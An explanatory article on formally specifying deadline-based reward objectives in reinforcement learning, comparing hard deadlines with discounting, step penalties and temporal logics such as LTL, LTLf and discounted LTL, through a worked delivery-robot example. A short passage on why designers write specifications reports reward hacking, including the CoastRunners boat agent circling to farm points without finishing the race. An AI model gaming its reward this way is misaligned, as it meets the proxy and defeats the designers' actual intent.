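# Formal specification of time-bounded reward objectives in reinforcement learning

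## Agents, rewards and formal specifications

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent receives a reward, which is a number, after each action, and designers choose the rewards so that the behaviour they want earns a high total. Engineers have used the method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models.

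A time-bounded objective requires the agent to reach the reward by a deadline, which may be set as a number of steps or an amount of elapsed time. A formal specification states such an objective in a language with exact rules of meaning, so that any complete record of the agent's behaviour either meets the objective or fails it. The subject combines agents from reinforcement learning with languages from formal verification, the part of computer science concerned with proving that programs and machines behave correctly.

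### The decision process

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), defines an MDP as a set S of states, a set A of actions, a distribution η₀ over starting states, and a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For a delivery robot, a state might be a position in a building and an action a move into the next corridor. "Markov" means that the probability of reaching s′ depends only on the robot's current state and action, not on how it got there.

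A policy π is the agent's rule for acting, where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Following a policy produces a run, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, in which each step consists of an action and the move that follows it. Many tasks end when the robot arrives or breaks down, or after a fixed number H of steps, called the horizon. A run that ends in this way, s₀, a₀, …, sₙ with n ≤ H, is an episode, and the agent then starts again. In reinforcement learning the agent does not know T. It has a simulator, or the real machine, which it can reset to a starting state and move forward one action at a time, and it must learn from the results which actions lead to reward.

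What they pay is the business of the reward function, r(s, a), a number for taking action a in state s. The return adds up the rewards of a run, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run never ends. Over a finite horizon the sum is finite anyway, so some authors drop the discount by setting γ = 1. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) does this throughout. With or without discounting, the agent seeks the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the runs that the policy can produce.

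### Rewards that depend on history

The reward function r(s, a) does not take past states or actions as input. As Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) explain in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, the Markov property covers rewards as well as state transitions, so the next state and the reward both depend only on the current state and action. This is not a problem for a task like "be at the charging station", which concerns only the agent's present location.

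A reward function r(s, a) cannot express a deadline if the state s records only a robot's position. Suppose the robot should earn 1 for bringing coffee within ten steps of the request. In one run it reaches the desk and hands over the cup after eight steps, and in another after fourteen. The position and action are the same in both runs, so r(s, a) is the same number, but the task requires 1 in the first run and 0 in the second.

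*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) introduced decision processes with non-Markovian reward, using the example of coffee delivered within k steps of a request. Its reward function takes the whole history ⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩ as its argument. This makes the reward function more expressive, but the standard methods for solving an MDP fail when the same state can be worth different amounts on different occasions, because they compute each state's value from the values of its possible successors. The best action can also depend on history. A robot with two steps left to deliver the coffee may have reason to move differently from one in the same place with eight steps left.

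Objectives that depend on the order of events raise the same problem as those that depend on timing. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of a robot that must travel from s to t and back to s. In a corridor halfway between the two, the right reward depends on which leg of the trip the robot is on, but r(s, a) depends only on the current state and action.

An ordinary reward can still capture some history-dependent tasks. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some pairs of task and environment, no Markov reward function captures the task. It also gives polynomial-time algorithms that decide whether such a function exists for a given pair and return it if it does. The answer depends on the environment as well as the task. In some environments, the robot's position determines how long it has been travelling, so a reward on positions can express a time bound without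 a separate clock.

When the agent's position doesn't show how long it took to arrive, the usual fix is to enlarge the state. If the state includes the number of steps since the request, the eight-step arrival and the fourteen-step arrival are different states, and r can assign them different rewards. Bacchus and colleagues say that finding a compact enlargement by hand takes "considerable cleverness", and their main result is an algorithm that constructs one automatically from a logical formula. More recent work uses reward machines for a similar purpose. These are finite automata that track the relevant history and output rewards based on it.

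### Traces, specifications and satisfaction

A specification sets the reward function aside and states directly which runs count as success. For that it needs a vocabulary of facts. Guo, Işik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, use the common notation: AP is a set of atomic propositions, yes-or-no facts such as "request" or "goal", and a labelling function L: S → 2^AP assigns to each state the set of facts that are true there. A run s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … then yields a trace, L(s₀)L(s₁)L(s₂)…. If a request comes in at the start, and the robot passes through two corridors where nothing of note is true and then arrives, the trace is

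{request} ∅ ∅ {goal}

with ∅ for a state in which none of the listed facts holds.

A specification can refer to the world only through labels, as Bacchiani's definition makes explicit, so the choice of labels limits what anyone can specify. If the labels record arrivals but not requests, no specification over them can express "within ten steps of the request". *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) formally requires the labelling to preserve enough of the history for the trace alone to determine the reward and whether the episode has ended. The paper also classifies the trace at a given moment as a goal trace if the episode has ended with the task done, a dead-end trace if it has ended without the task being done, and an incomplete trace otherwise.

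A specification, φ, is a set of acceptable traces, and τ ⊨ φ (read "τ satisfies φ") means that the trace τ belongs to the set. The coffee specification contains every trace in which "goal" comes at most ten positions after a "request". Listing such a set is impractical, so designers describe it with a formula in a temporal logic, which has operators like "eventually" and "until". The set may contain infinite traces, which classical temporal logic handles, but Adalat and Belardinelli observe that finite traces are the natural fit for reinforcement learning because episodes end. Sets of finite sequences can also define history-dependent reward. *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards* (2013) defines a behaviour as a set of finite state sequences, and the agent receives its reward whenever the run so far belongs to the set.

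Since the environment involves chance, a policy usually satisfies a specification on some runs and violates it on others. The satisfaction probability measures how often it succeeds:

Pr(π ⊨ φ) = E[1(τ ⊨ φ)]

Here 1(τ ⊨ φ) equals 1 if the trace satisfies φ and 0 if it does not, and E averages over the runs that π produces. This average can be estimated by running the policy a thousand times and taking the fraction of runs that succeed. The objective has no partial credit, so in the coffee task, delivery on the eleventh step after the request counts the same as no delivery.

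With a finite horizon of H steps, satisfaction probability can be expressed as an expected return. Jothimurugan and colleagues do this by giving a reward of 1 after H steps if the run satisfies φ, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected return equals the satisfaction probability. Discounting multiplies every policy's expected return by the same constant, because the reward always comes at the same step, so the same policies are optimal for both measures.

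The trick requires a step at which the outcome is settled. "Reach the goal eventually", with no limit, has no such step, because a robot that has not yet arrived might still do so. The tutorial cites a result of Yang, Littman and Carbin on when a learning algorithm can guarantee, with high confidence, a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples that does not depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Without extra knowledge of the environment, this guarantee is possible exactly when the first H steps of a run always decide whether the specification is met, for some fixed H. "Reach the goal" meets this condition if the number of steps from the start is limited.

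The reward this conversion produces is still hard to learn from. It depends on the whole run, so the agent needs some memory of the past, and the reward comes only once per episode. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, name these as the two basic difficulties of the field. An untrained agent may go through a great many episodes before its first success.

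### Why designers write specifications

Given that difficulty, one might ask why anyone bothers. The reason is that a hand-written reward has to do two jobs at once. Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that it conflates what the agent should accomplish with what will help it learn. In a warehouse, paying only for delivered boxes gives a beginner almost no feedback, so the designer adds a payment for getting closer and a penalty for collisions, and each added number can shift which behaviour earns the most. Agents find the gap between the numbers and the intention. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, one of the cases that Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected, points for hitting targets were supposed to stand in for winning the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It outscored human players by 20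 percent on average and did not finish the course. Benchmarks are no safer: for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers scripted policies that hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned high scores under the rewards that the HumanoidBench suite provides for walking and crawling. A specification such as "eventually reach the target, and always avoid obstacles" leaves the teaching to some other mechanism and states only the goal. (So does a plain English sentence, but Guo and colleagues point out that natural language can be ambiguous, which makes it hard to check whether an agent has complied.)

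A precise specification can still be incomplete. "Every request gets coffee within ten steps" is true of any run in which nobody makes a request, so a robot that learns to stay where no one can ask for coffee satisfies it with probability 1. Bacchiani shows that the satisfaction probability can fail to reveal whether a rule was ever triggered, using a small grid world with a rule of the form "if you visit this square, you must later visit that one". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One triggers the rule and then obeys it, while the other never triggers it, yet both have satisfaction probability 1 and the same return. Anyone who specifies a deadline relative to an event should therefore also check that the event occurs.

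### The delivery robot

A small example shows most of what is distinctive about deadlines. A delivery robot starts at a depot, and its only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. It can take a slow route, which takes 5 steps and always succeeds, or a short route, which takes 2 steps and succeeds with probability 0.8. If the short route fails, the robot is lost and the episode ends after those 2 steps with no reward.

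In the MDP, the robot has two actions at the depot, one for each route, and after that it can only continue. The labels "goal" and "lost" give three possible traces.

| Route | Outcome | Probability, given the route | Trace | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | arrives after 5 steps | 1 | ∅ ∅ ∅ ∅ ∅ {goal} | 1 |
| Short | arrives after 2 steps | 0.8 | ∅ ∅ {goal} | 1 |
| Short | lost after 2 steps | 0.2 | ∅ ∅ {lost} | 0 |

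A policy here is just the probability of choosing the short route. An agent that gets lost stays lost, so it cannot try again.

Everywhere except at the goal, the robot's position reveals how many steps it has taken. At the goal it does not, since the robot may have taken 2 or 5, and a reward attached to the goal pays the same for both. (A designer could attach the reward to the last stretch of each route instead. That works only because this robot cannot wait or turn back.)

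The set-up so far has no deadline. Adding one requires choosing how to express it and whether to measure it in steps or seconds. A discount factor, a penalty for every step and a hard cut-off all encourage the robot to hurry, but they may not favour the same route. The unit matters because the 2 and the 5 count steps, and a trace has one entry per step with no record of how long the step lasted. If the short route uses a lift that takes a minute per step, while each corridor on the longer route takes a few seconds, the route with fewer steps takes more time.

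## Reaching a reward by a deadline, compared with discounting and time penalties

With a deadline of k steps, the delivery robot should take whichever route gives it the better chance of reaching the goal in k steps or fewer. Verification researchers call the best achievable chance the step-bounded reachability probability. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) defines it, for a starting state s, as a maximum over policies:

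max over π of Pr_π(τ ≤ k | s₀ = s)

Here G denotes the set of goal states rather than the return. τ is the number of steps the agent takes to first enter G, with τ = ∞ if it never does. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the worst policy's probability of reaching G by the deadline.

### The recursion

The maximum ranges over every policy, including policies that remember the whole run, so comparing them one at a time is hopeless. A recursion on the number of remaining steps finds the answer without doing so. Let V_k(s) be the best chance of reaching G from s with k steps left. Then

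V_k(s) = 1, if s is in G

V₀(s) = 0, if s is not in G

V_k(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · V_{k−1}(s′), if s is not in G and k ≥ 1

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. An agent at the goal has succeeded, and an agent elsewhere with no steps left has failed. In every other case the agent spends one step on an action, lands in some s′, and faces the same problem with k − 1 steps. Hahn and Hartmanns (2016), in *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, give the standard procedure, which is a loop. It starts with 1 for the goal states and 0 for all others, then applies the third line to every other state k times. After k rounds the answer is exact. The chance of arriving eventually, with no limit, takes an open-ended number of rounds, until the values settle.

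The robot's slow route passes through four corridors before the goal. In the last corridor, V₁ = 1, in the one before it, V₂ = 1, and so on back to the depot, where the slow route has value 1 with five steps left and 0 with four. Midway along the short route, V₁ = 0.8, so from the depot that route has value 0.8 whenever at least two steps remain.

| Steps allowed, k | V_k(depot) | Best route |
|---|---|---|
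| 0 or 1 | 0 | neither arrives |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 0.8 | short |
| 5 or more | 1 | slow |

Running the loop up to k = 5 also gives the answers for all smaller deadlines, but no single policy achieves them all. For example, no policy has a 0.8 chance of arriving by step 2 and is also certain to arrive by step 5, so the designer has to decide which deadline matters.

In larger problems, the best action can change during the run. Hahn and Hartmanns give an example with a budget of retries, where the highest achievable success probability is 0.25 with a budget of 0, 0.4 with a budget of 1, and 1 with no limit. For larger budgets, the best policy keeps retrying an action that is certain to succeed eventually, then switches to a quicker but riskier action when the budget is almost gone. The policy's choice of action must therefore depend on the remaining budget.

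### Four objectives that resemble a deadline

Designers often encourage an agent to finish quickly without setting a deadline. The table compares a deadline with four common alternatives. N is the number of steps before the episode ends, whether in success or failure. The agent minimises the expected time and maximises the other quantities.

| Objective | Formula | Slow route | Short route | Slow route wins when |
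|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline of k steps | Pr(τ ≤ k) | 1 if k ≥ 5, else 0 | 0.8 if k ≥ 2, else 0 | k ≥ 5 |
| Discounted reward | E[γ^τ] | γ⁵ | 0.8γ² | γ > 0.928 |
| Penalty c per step | E[1(τ < ∞) − cN] | 1 − 5c | 0.8 − 2c | c < 0.0667 |
| Expected time to the goal | E[τ] | 5 | ∞ | always |
| Rewards summed over H steps, goal pays once | E[r₁ + … + r_H] | 1 if H ≥ 5, else 0 | 0.8 if H ≥ 2, else 0 | H ≥ 5 |

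A discounting agent prefers the slow route when γ⁵ > 0.8γ², or γ > 0.8^(1/3) ≈ 0.928, regardless of the deadline. With γ = 0.95, the slow route is worth 0.774 and the short one 0.722, so the robot takes the slow route and arrives at step 5. It therefore always misses a deadline of 4, which the short route would have met in 80 percent of runs. With γ = 0.9, the values are 0.590 and 0.648, so the robot takes the short route. This suits a deadline of 4, but with a deadline of 5 the slow route would have been certain to succeed.

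The designer cannot choose γ from the deadline alone. The threshold of 0.928 comes from the short route's success rate and the three steps it saves. If the short route succeeded only half the time, the threshold would be 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 0.794, with the deadline unchanged. To set γ correctly, the designer would need to know the probabilities that the agent is supposed to learn.

A penalty of c per step has the same weakness, and the preferred route changes at c = 0.2/3 ≈ 0.0667. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) treats a small penalty per step as equivalent to discounting, and for the robot the two thresholds are close, since 1 − 0.928 is about 0.072. They differ because a failed run also incurs the penalty, while under discounting it gets 0 however long it took. If a lost robot stayed switched on and was penalized until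 step 5, the short route's average penalty would be 2.6c instead of 2c, and the threshold would rise to 0.083. Once c exceeds 0.4, both routes have a negative average return, so a robot that could end the episode at the depot would do best to end it there.

Minimising expected time, the objective that seems closest to meeting a deadline, favours different routes depending on how one counts runs that never arrive. Hahn and Hartmanns count their time as infinite, the usual convention in verification. Any chance of getting lost then makes the short route's expected time infinite, so the robot takes the slow route even when the deadline is 4. If one averages over successful runs only, the short route takes 2 steps and the slow route takes 5, so the robot takes the short route even when the deadline is 5.

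Summing rewards over a fixed number of steps gives exactly the deadline objective when the goal gives its reward once, but not when it gives reward repeatedly. Suppose the robot receives 1 for every step at which it is at the goal. Over H steps, the slow route collects H − 4 and the short route collects 0.8(H − 1) on average. With H = 5, the slow route collects 1 and the short route averages 3.2, so the robot takes the short route even though the slow one is certain to reach the goal in time. The routes tie at H = 16, and the slow route is better only when H is larger.

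Like a deadline, a finite sum gives no weight to anything after step H. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as it could in a fixed time, with the remaining time given as an input. It learned to hop forward efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end, falling over as time ran out.

### A discount factor as a random deadline

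Discounting does correspond to a deadline of a kind, though not a fixed one. Suppose that before every step a biased coin lets the robot continue with probability γ and otherwise ends the run. Let D be the number of steps the coin allows. Then Pr(D ≥ n) = γⁿ, since the robot needs n lucky tosses in a row. A run that needs τ steps to reach the goal gets them with probability γ^τ, provided that the coin does not depend on what the robot does. Averaging over runs gives

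Pr(τ ≤ D) = E[γ^τ]

So an agent that maximises discounted reward is maximising its chance of reaching the reward before a random deadline drawn from a geometric distribution. With γ = 0.95, there is a 5 percent chance at each step that time runs out.

Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, trace the idea to a 1970 book by Derman. They prove that, for rewards spread over a whole run, a discounted infinite sum has the same expected value as an undiscounted sum that stops at a geometric random time. They caution that only the expectations agree. With γ = 0.95, the slow route's discounted return is 0.774 in every run, whereas with a random deadline the robot earns a reward of 1 in 77.4 percent of runs and nothing in the rest. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) applies the same independent random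 deadline to an agent that must reach a target before it reaches a set of fatal states.

If γ is the probability that the process continues after each step, an engineer can estimate it. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process that takes one step per hour and has a 70 percent chance of lasting 20 years, or about 175,000 steps. This gives a γ of about 0.999998, which leaves an agent almost no incentive to finish a five-step task quickly. The estimate assumes that the agent's behaviour does not affect when the process ends. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that a single γ may be inaccurate when states or actions affect the time of termination, as they do for a robot that drains its battery faster on stairs.

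Replacing a fixed deadline with a random one of the same average length changes the task substantially. The random deadline D has mean γ/(1 − γ), so γ = 5/6 gives the robot five steps on average. In one run out of six it gets no steps at all, and in almost as many it gets ten or more. The slow route takes five steps and always meets a fixed deadline of 5, but it now succeeds with probability (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.40. The short route succeeds with probability 0.8 × (5/6)² ≈ 0.56, so the robot takes it. The average deadline has to rise to about 13 steps before the slow route is more likely to succeed.

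The random deadline is also memoryless, so however long the robot has been walking, the expected number of steps before the deadline is the same as it was at the depot. An approaching fixed deadline changes which risks are worth taking, but under a constant γ, urgency does not increase with time.

One can still extract some information about a fixed deadline from a discounted value. *SUN* (2026), a paper on agents that seek out novel states, proves that if a policy has discounted value V = E[γ^τ], then for every n

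Pr(τ ≤ n) ≥ V − γ^(n+1)

This holds because runs that arrive by step n contribute at most 1 each to the average, and later runs contribute at most γ^(n+1). The guarantee is weak near the deadlines that matter for the robot. For the slow route with γ = 0.95, the lower bound on the probability of arrival by step 5 is 0.04, although the true probability is 1. The bound reaches 0.73 only when the deadline is extended to 60 steps.

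### Hard and soft deadlines

A random deadline D need not be geometric. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) shows that any distribution of episode lengths amounts to a general discount, in which a reward at step n has weight w(n) = Pr(D ≥ n). The objective for a single goal becomes E[w(τ)]. With a fixed, or hard, deadline, w(n) is 1 up to step k and 0 afterwards. With a soft deadline, w falls gradually, so a late arrival is worth less than an early one but more than nothing.

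The shape of w reflects how the risk of running out of time changes during the run. With ordinary discounting, the risk is the same at every step. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) considers an agent that knows the risk is constant but not how large it is. If the agent's uncertainty about the risk follows a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, the weight after time t is (β/(β + t))^α, which is called hyperbolic discounting when α = 1. The agent grows more patient over time because surviving longer is evidence that the risk is low. With a hard deadline, the risk instead increases, staying at zero until step k, when the run is certain to end.

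Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026), in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, consider both hard and soft deadlines in statistical testing. An analyst collects data one observation at a time, betting against a hypothesis, and rejects it once the winnings reach a set level. Because a rejection may come too late to be useful, the analyst's reward depends on the time t of rejection. The paper considers a hard cut-off at T, the exponential e^(−t/T), and a logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^((t−T)/β)), which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 around T. For the exponential reward, it derives an approximately optimal rule that places the same bet every round. In general, the best bet depends on the time and the evidence gathered so far.

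Replacing a hard deadline with a logistic curve can change which route the robot should take. With T = 5 and β = 1, the slow route arrives at the curve's midpoint and earns 0.5, while the short route earns 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A hard deadline of 5 would favour the slow route. A designer who regards step 5 as fully on time has to move the midpoint later or make the curve much steeper.

### Soft deadlines in temporal logic

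Many tasks involve more than reaching one goal. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes them with operators such as "eventually" and "always". In two variants of LTL, these operators include a soft deadline.

Littman and colleagues proposed geometric LTL in 2017 as a language for specifying reinforcement-learning tasks. Each operator expires with probability 1 − λ at each step. "Eventually goal" is true if the robot reaches the goal before the operator expires, and "always safe" is true if no violation occurs before then. The first formula holds with probability λⁿ if the robot reaches the goal at step n, and the second holds with probability 1 − λⁿ if the first violation occurs at step n. For the delivery robot, the probability of "eventually goal" is E[λ^τ], which equals the discounted reward with γ = λ, so the ranking of the two routes reverses at the same value, 0.928.

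Nested operators cause difficulties. "Eventually, the robot is always safe" has two expiries, and a definition has to fix when the inner one starts to run. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) describes the meaning of nested operators in geometric LTL as unclear.

They work instead with discounted LTL, which Almagor, Boker and Kupferman had introduced for checking systems whose behaviour is already known. There is no random expiry here. A formula assigns each run a score between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the average score. Writing F_λ p for "eventually p" with discount λ, the rules are:

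- F_λ p scores λⁿ if p first holds at step n, and 0 if it never does.
- "Always p" scores 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n, and 1 if it never fails.
- "Not" turns a score v into 1 − v.
- "Or" takes the larger of two scores and "and" takes the smaller.

For a single "eventually" or "always", the discounted LTL score equals the probability that geometric LTL would give, but the two differ when a formula combines these operators. Take "eventually goal, and always safe" with λ = 0.9, in a run that reaches the goal at step 5 and has its first violation at step 10. The individual scores are 0.59 and 0.65, and discounted LTL gives the run the lower of the two, 0.59. In geometric LTL, if the two operators expire independently, both hold with probability 0.59 × 0.65 ≈ 0.38.

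Discounting usually has the advantage that the agent needs no memory beyond the current state. Alur and colleagues show that this does not hold for the logic. In one of their examples, an agent can stay in a state where p holds or leave it for good, and the formula is the deliberately conflicting "always p, and eventually not p". Staying for n steps scores min(1 − λⁿ, λⁿ), which is highest when λⁿ is near one half. The agent should therefore stay about 7 steps when λ = 0.9 and about 69 when λ = 0.99, so it has to count its steps, and the count it needs grows as λ approaches 1.

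If the formula uses two different discount factors, finite memory may not be enough for an optimal policy. In the paper's example, the agent waits in one state for a random number of steps before it can move to a second state, where it must choose how long to stay. One part of the formula rewards a long stay and another rewards moving on soon. Since the two parts decay at different rates, the best length of stay grows with the initial wait. That wait has no upper limit, so no finite memory can record it. When all the operators share one discount factor, Alur and colleagues prove that a finite reward machine can reproduce the score exactly, so an optimal policy with finite memory exists and an algorithm can compute it. With different factors, computing an optimal policy was an open problem even for a known environment.

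Alur and colleagues prove a more favourable result on learning, which is that every discounted LTL formula has the learning guarantee that is out of reach for goals with no time limit. For example, a robot in a safe state might have two actions, one that is safe and one that leads out of the state with a tiny probability δ. Under ordinary LTL, "always safe" has probability 1 with the first action and 0 with the second, and no fixed number of trials is enough to tell them apart for every possible δ. Under discounted LTL, a small δ means that the first violation usually comes late, so both actions score close to 1 and the agent does not need to tell them apart.

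The proof uses a hard horizon. Two runs that agree for the first T steps can differ in score by at most λ^T, so the algorithm ignores later steps once λ^T is below the tolerated error ε. With λ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, it needs T = 90. The paper notes that a fixed horizon with a logic for finite traces also makes learning possible, but formulas can then express less, because "p again and again" and "from some point on, always p" both come to mean that p holds at the last step. A task like "reach the goal within k steps" is not affected by this limitation. Learnability is therefore a reason to choose discounted LTL over unbounded LTL, but not over a hard deadline.

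### Is discounting good enough?

In a deterministic environment, discounting can replace a deadline. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the best discounted value of a state is then the discount factor raised to the smallest number of steps in which the agent can safely arrive, so maximising it means taking the shortest safe path. That path meets every deadline that any safe path can meet, so the designer doesn't need to know the deadline. The same holds in a stochastic environment if one policy is at least as likely as every other to have arrived by each step. Discounting and the deadline can favour different policies only when no policy is best at every step, as in the robot example, where one route is more likely to have arrived by step 4 and the other by step 5.

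Discounting is also simpler to use. Because the deadline it implies is memoryless, an agent with a discounted reward at the goal can always take the same action in a given state and needs only one set of values, whereas a hard deadline requires one for each number of remaining steps. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to arrive early, which a hard deadline does not. With ten steps left before a hard deadline, a robot on the five-step slow route succeeds with probability 1 whether it sets off immediately or waits five steps first, while discounting favors setting off immediately.

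Ayoub and colleagues make the strongest positive case, for language models that reason at length before answering. Each unit of text, or token, counts as a step, and a correct final answer earns 1. Let p be a policy's success probability and L the average length of its successful runs. For γ close to 1, the discounted value is approximately

p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

Ayoub and colleagues prove that, with a finite set of candidate policies, the best policy under any discount factor γ above some threshold succeeds as often as possible and, among the policies that do so, has the shortest successful runs. The threshold depends on the problem, and for the delivery robot it is 0.928. In their experiments on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, models trained with a discount wrote substantially shorter answers and matched the accuracy of models trained without one.

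This is good evidence for discounting when being late is merely undesirable, but the ordering is wrong when being late counts as failure. With a deadline of 4, an agent that puts eventual success first takes the slow route and always fails, and moving γ closer to 1 only strengthens its preference for that route.

A smaller γ would fix that case, but in some tasks no γ works. Suppose the deadline is 4 steps and the robot can choose between stairs, which always take 4 steps, and a lift, which takes 1 step half the time and 5 steps otherwise. The stairs always meet the deadline, while the lift meets it only half the time. But the lift's discounted value, (γ + γ⁵)/2, is larger than the stairs' value, γ⁴, for every γ between 0 and 1. A penalty per step also favours the lift, as does minimising the expected time, because the lift takes 3 steps on average. The curve γ^τ falls steeply at first and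 then flattens out, so an agent gains more from a very early arrival than it loses from an equally late one. Discounting therefore favours variable arrival times, even when meeting the deadline requires reliability.

Using a single action per state makes learning easier, but it is another reason discounting can fail when there is a deadline. Pardo and colleagues built a task in which a car is behind a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each step, queueing moves the car forward with probability 0.5, while overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. If the car otherwise stays where it is, a discounting agent should always queue if γ is above 6/7 and always overtake if γ is lower. With nine steps left, queueing succeeds about 0.2 percent of the time and overtaking 13 percent. With unlimited time, queueing is certain to succeed, while overtaking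 at every step succeeds only 35 percent of the time. An agent with a deadline therefore needs to choose between queueing and overtaking based on how much time it has left.

Discounted costs can fail more badly than discounted rewards. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot on a line of six positions, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. A move from position x costs x + 1, so the trip from 0 costs 15. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip's discounted cost is about 11.4. Pushing against the wall at position 0 forever costs 1 per step, for a discounted total of 10, so the optimal policy is to stay there. Leaving becomes optimal only if the discount factor is above about 0.916. A robot rewarded only for reaching the goal, with no costs, would not choose to stay at 0 forever, because it would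 receive no reward.

Some designers keep a discount to help learning and enforce the deadline by ending the episode when it passes. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) bounds the distortion that remains. Discounting is harmless when every episode ends at the same step, but episodes usually stop as soon as the agent succeeds or fails. The agent then maximises E[γ^N · 1(success)], where N is the step at which the episode ends, and this favours early success. With at most H steps per episode, this value lies between γ^H times the true success probability and the probability itself. Choosing γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H) therefore keeps the error within any chosen ξ, and γ = 1 removes it entirely. With a deadline of 4, the robot's slow route now earns nothing, so every γ gives the right answer. With a deadline of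 5, the routes differ by 0.2 in success probability, and setting ξ = 0.2 gives γ ≥ 0.8^(1/5) ≈ 0.956, slightly above the 0.928 the robot needs.

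## Writing deadlines in temporal logic

A designer who has settled on a hard deadline still has to decide what it demands, because people use "reward within k steps" for three different requirements:

- Arrive by k: the robot must reach the goal at step k or earlier.
- No late arrival: a reward counts only if it comes by step k, so a robot that reaches the goal at all must do so in time.
- Stop by k: the robot must be switched off from step k onwards, whether or not it has reached the goal.

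Temporal logic keeps them apart. With F for "eventually", G for "always", → for "if … then", and a limit after an operator for the steps it covers, the formulas are, in the same order:

F≤k goal

F goal → F≤k goal

G≥k off

The label "off" marks states where the robot is switched off. G no longer stands for the return or the set of goal states. The table applies a deadline of 4 to the delivery robot, which switches off when its episode ends, and to a robot that never switches on.

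| Run | Arrive by 4 | No late arrival | Stop by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow route, arrives at step 5 | fails | fails | fails |
| Short route, arrives at step 2 | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies |
| Short route, lost at step 2 | fails | satisfies | satisfies |
| Never leaves the depot | fails | satisfies | satisfies |

An agent that does nothing satisfies both "no late arrival" and "stop by 4" with probability 1. An agent that takes the short route does too, so a learner maximising satisfaction probability has no reason to make the trip under either objective. Taking the short route satisfies "arrive by 4" with probability 0.8, and doing nothing satisfies it with probability 0.

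"No late arrival" works as a rule for assigning rewards, but not as the specification the agent must satisfy, because an idle agent satisfies it without ever reaching the goal. If the designer gives a reward of 1 for arriving by step k and 0 for arriving later, the idle agent gets nothing, and the agent with the highest expected reward is also the one most likely to satisfy F≤k goal.

In *Getting to school on time*, Braun (2021) works with "arrive by k" and observes that research on temporal logic in reinforcement learning had largely overlooked it. One reason he gives is that the field's usual language evaluates a run over infinitely many steps, which a task like getting to school on time does not need.

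### Linear temporal logic on infinite and finite traces

That language is LTL, which computer scientists first used to specify programs for verification. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give its grammar, where a is any atomic proposition and each vertical bar separates one way of building a formula from the next:

φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | F φ | G φ | φ U φ

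The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". The other four are temporal operators, and their truth at position i of a trace depends on later positions:

- X φ ("next") is true if φ is true at position i + 1.
- F φ is true if φ is true at position i or at some later one.
- G φ is true if φ is true at position i and at every later one.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true at some position j ≥ i and φ is true at every position from i to j − 1.

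A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. Yang and colleagues translate three classic control tasks into formulas. Balancing a pole on a cart is `G up`, driving a car up a hill is `F goal`, and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is `F G up`.

LTL applies to infinite traces, so the delivery robot's last label has to repeat forever. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study LTLf, which keeps LTL's syntax but interprets it over finite traces. In LTLf, X φ also requires that a next position exists, so it is false at the last position for every φ. The formula ¬X true therefore holds only at the last position, and De Giacomo and Vardi abbreviate it as Last.

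Neither language has a built-in F≤k, but nested "next" operators can express it. For k = 3,

F≤3 goal = goal ∨ X(goal ∨ X(goal ∨ X goal))

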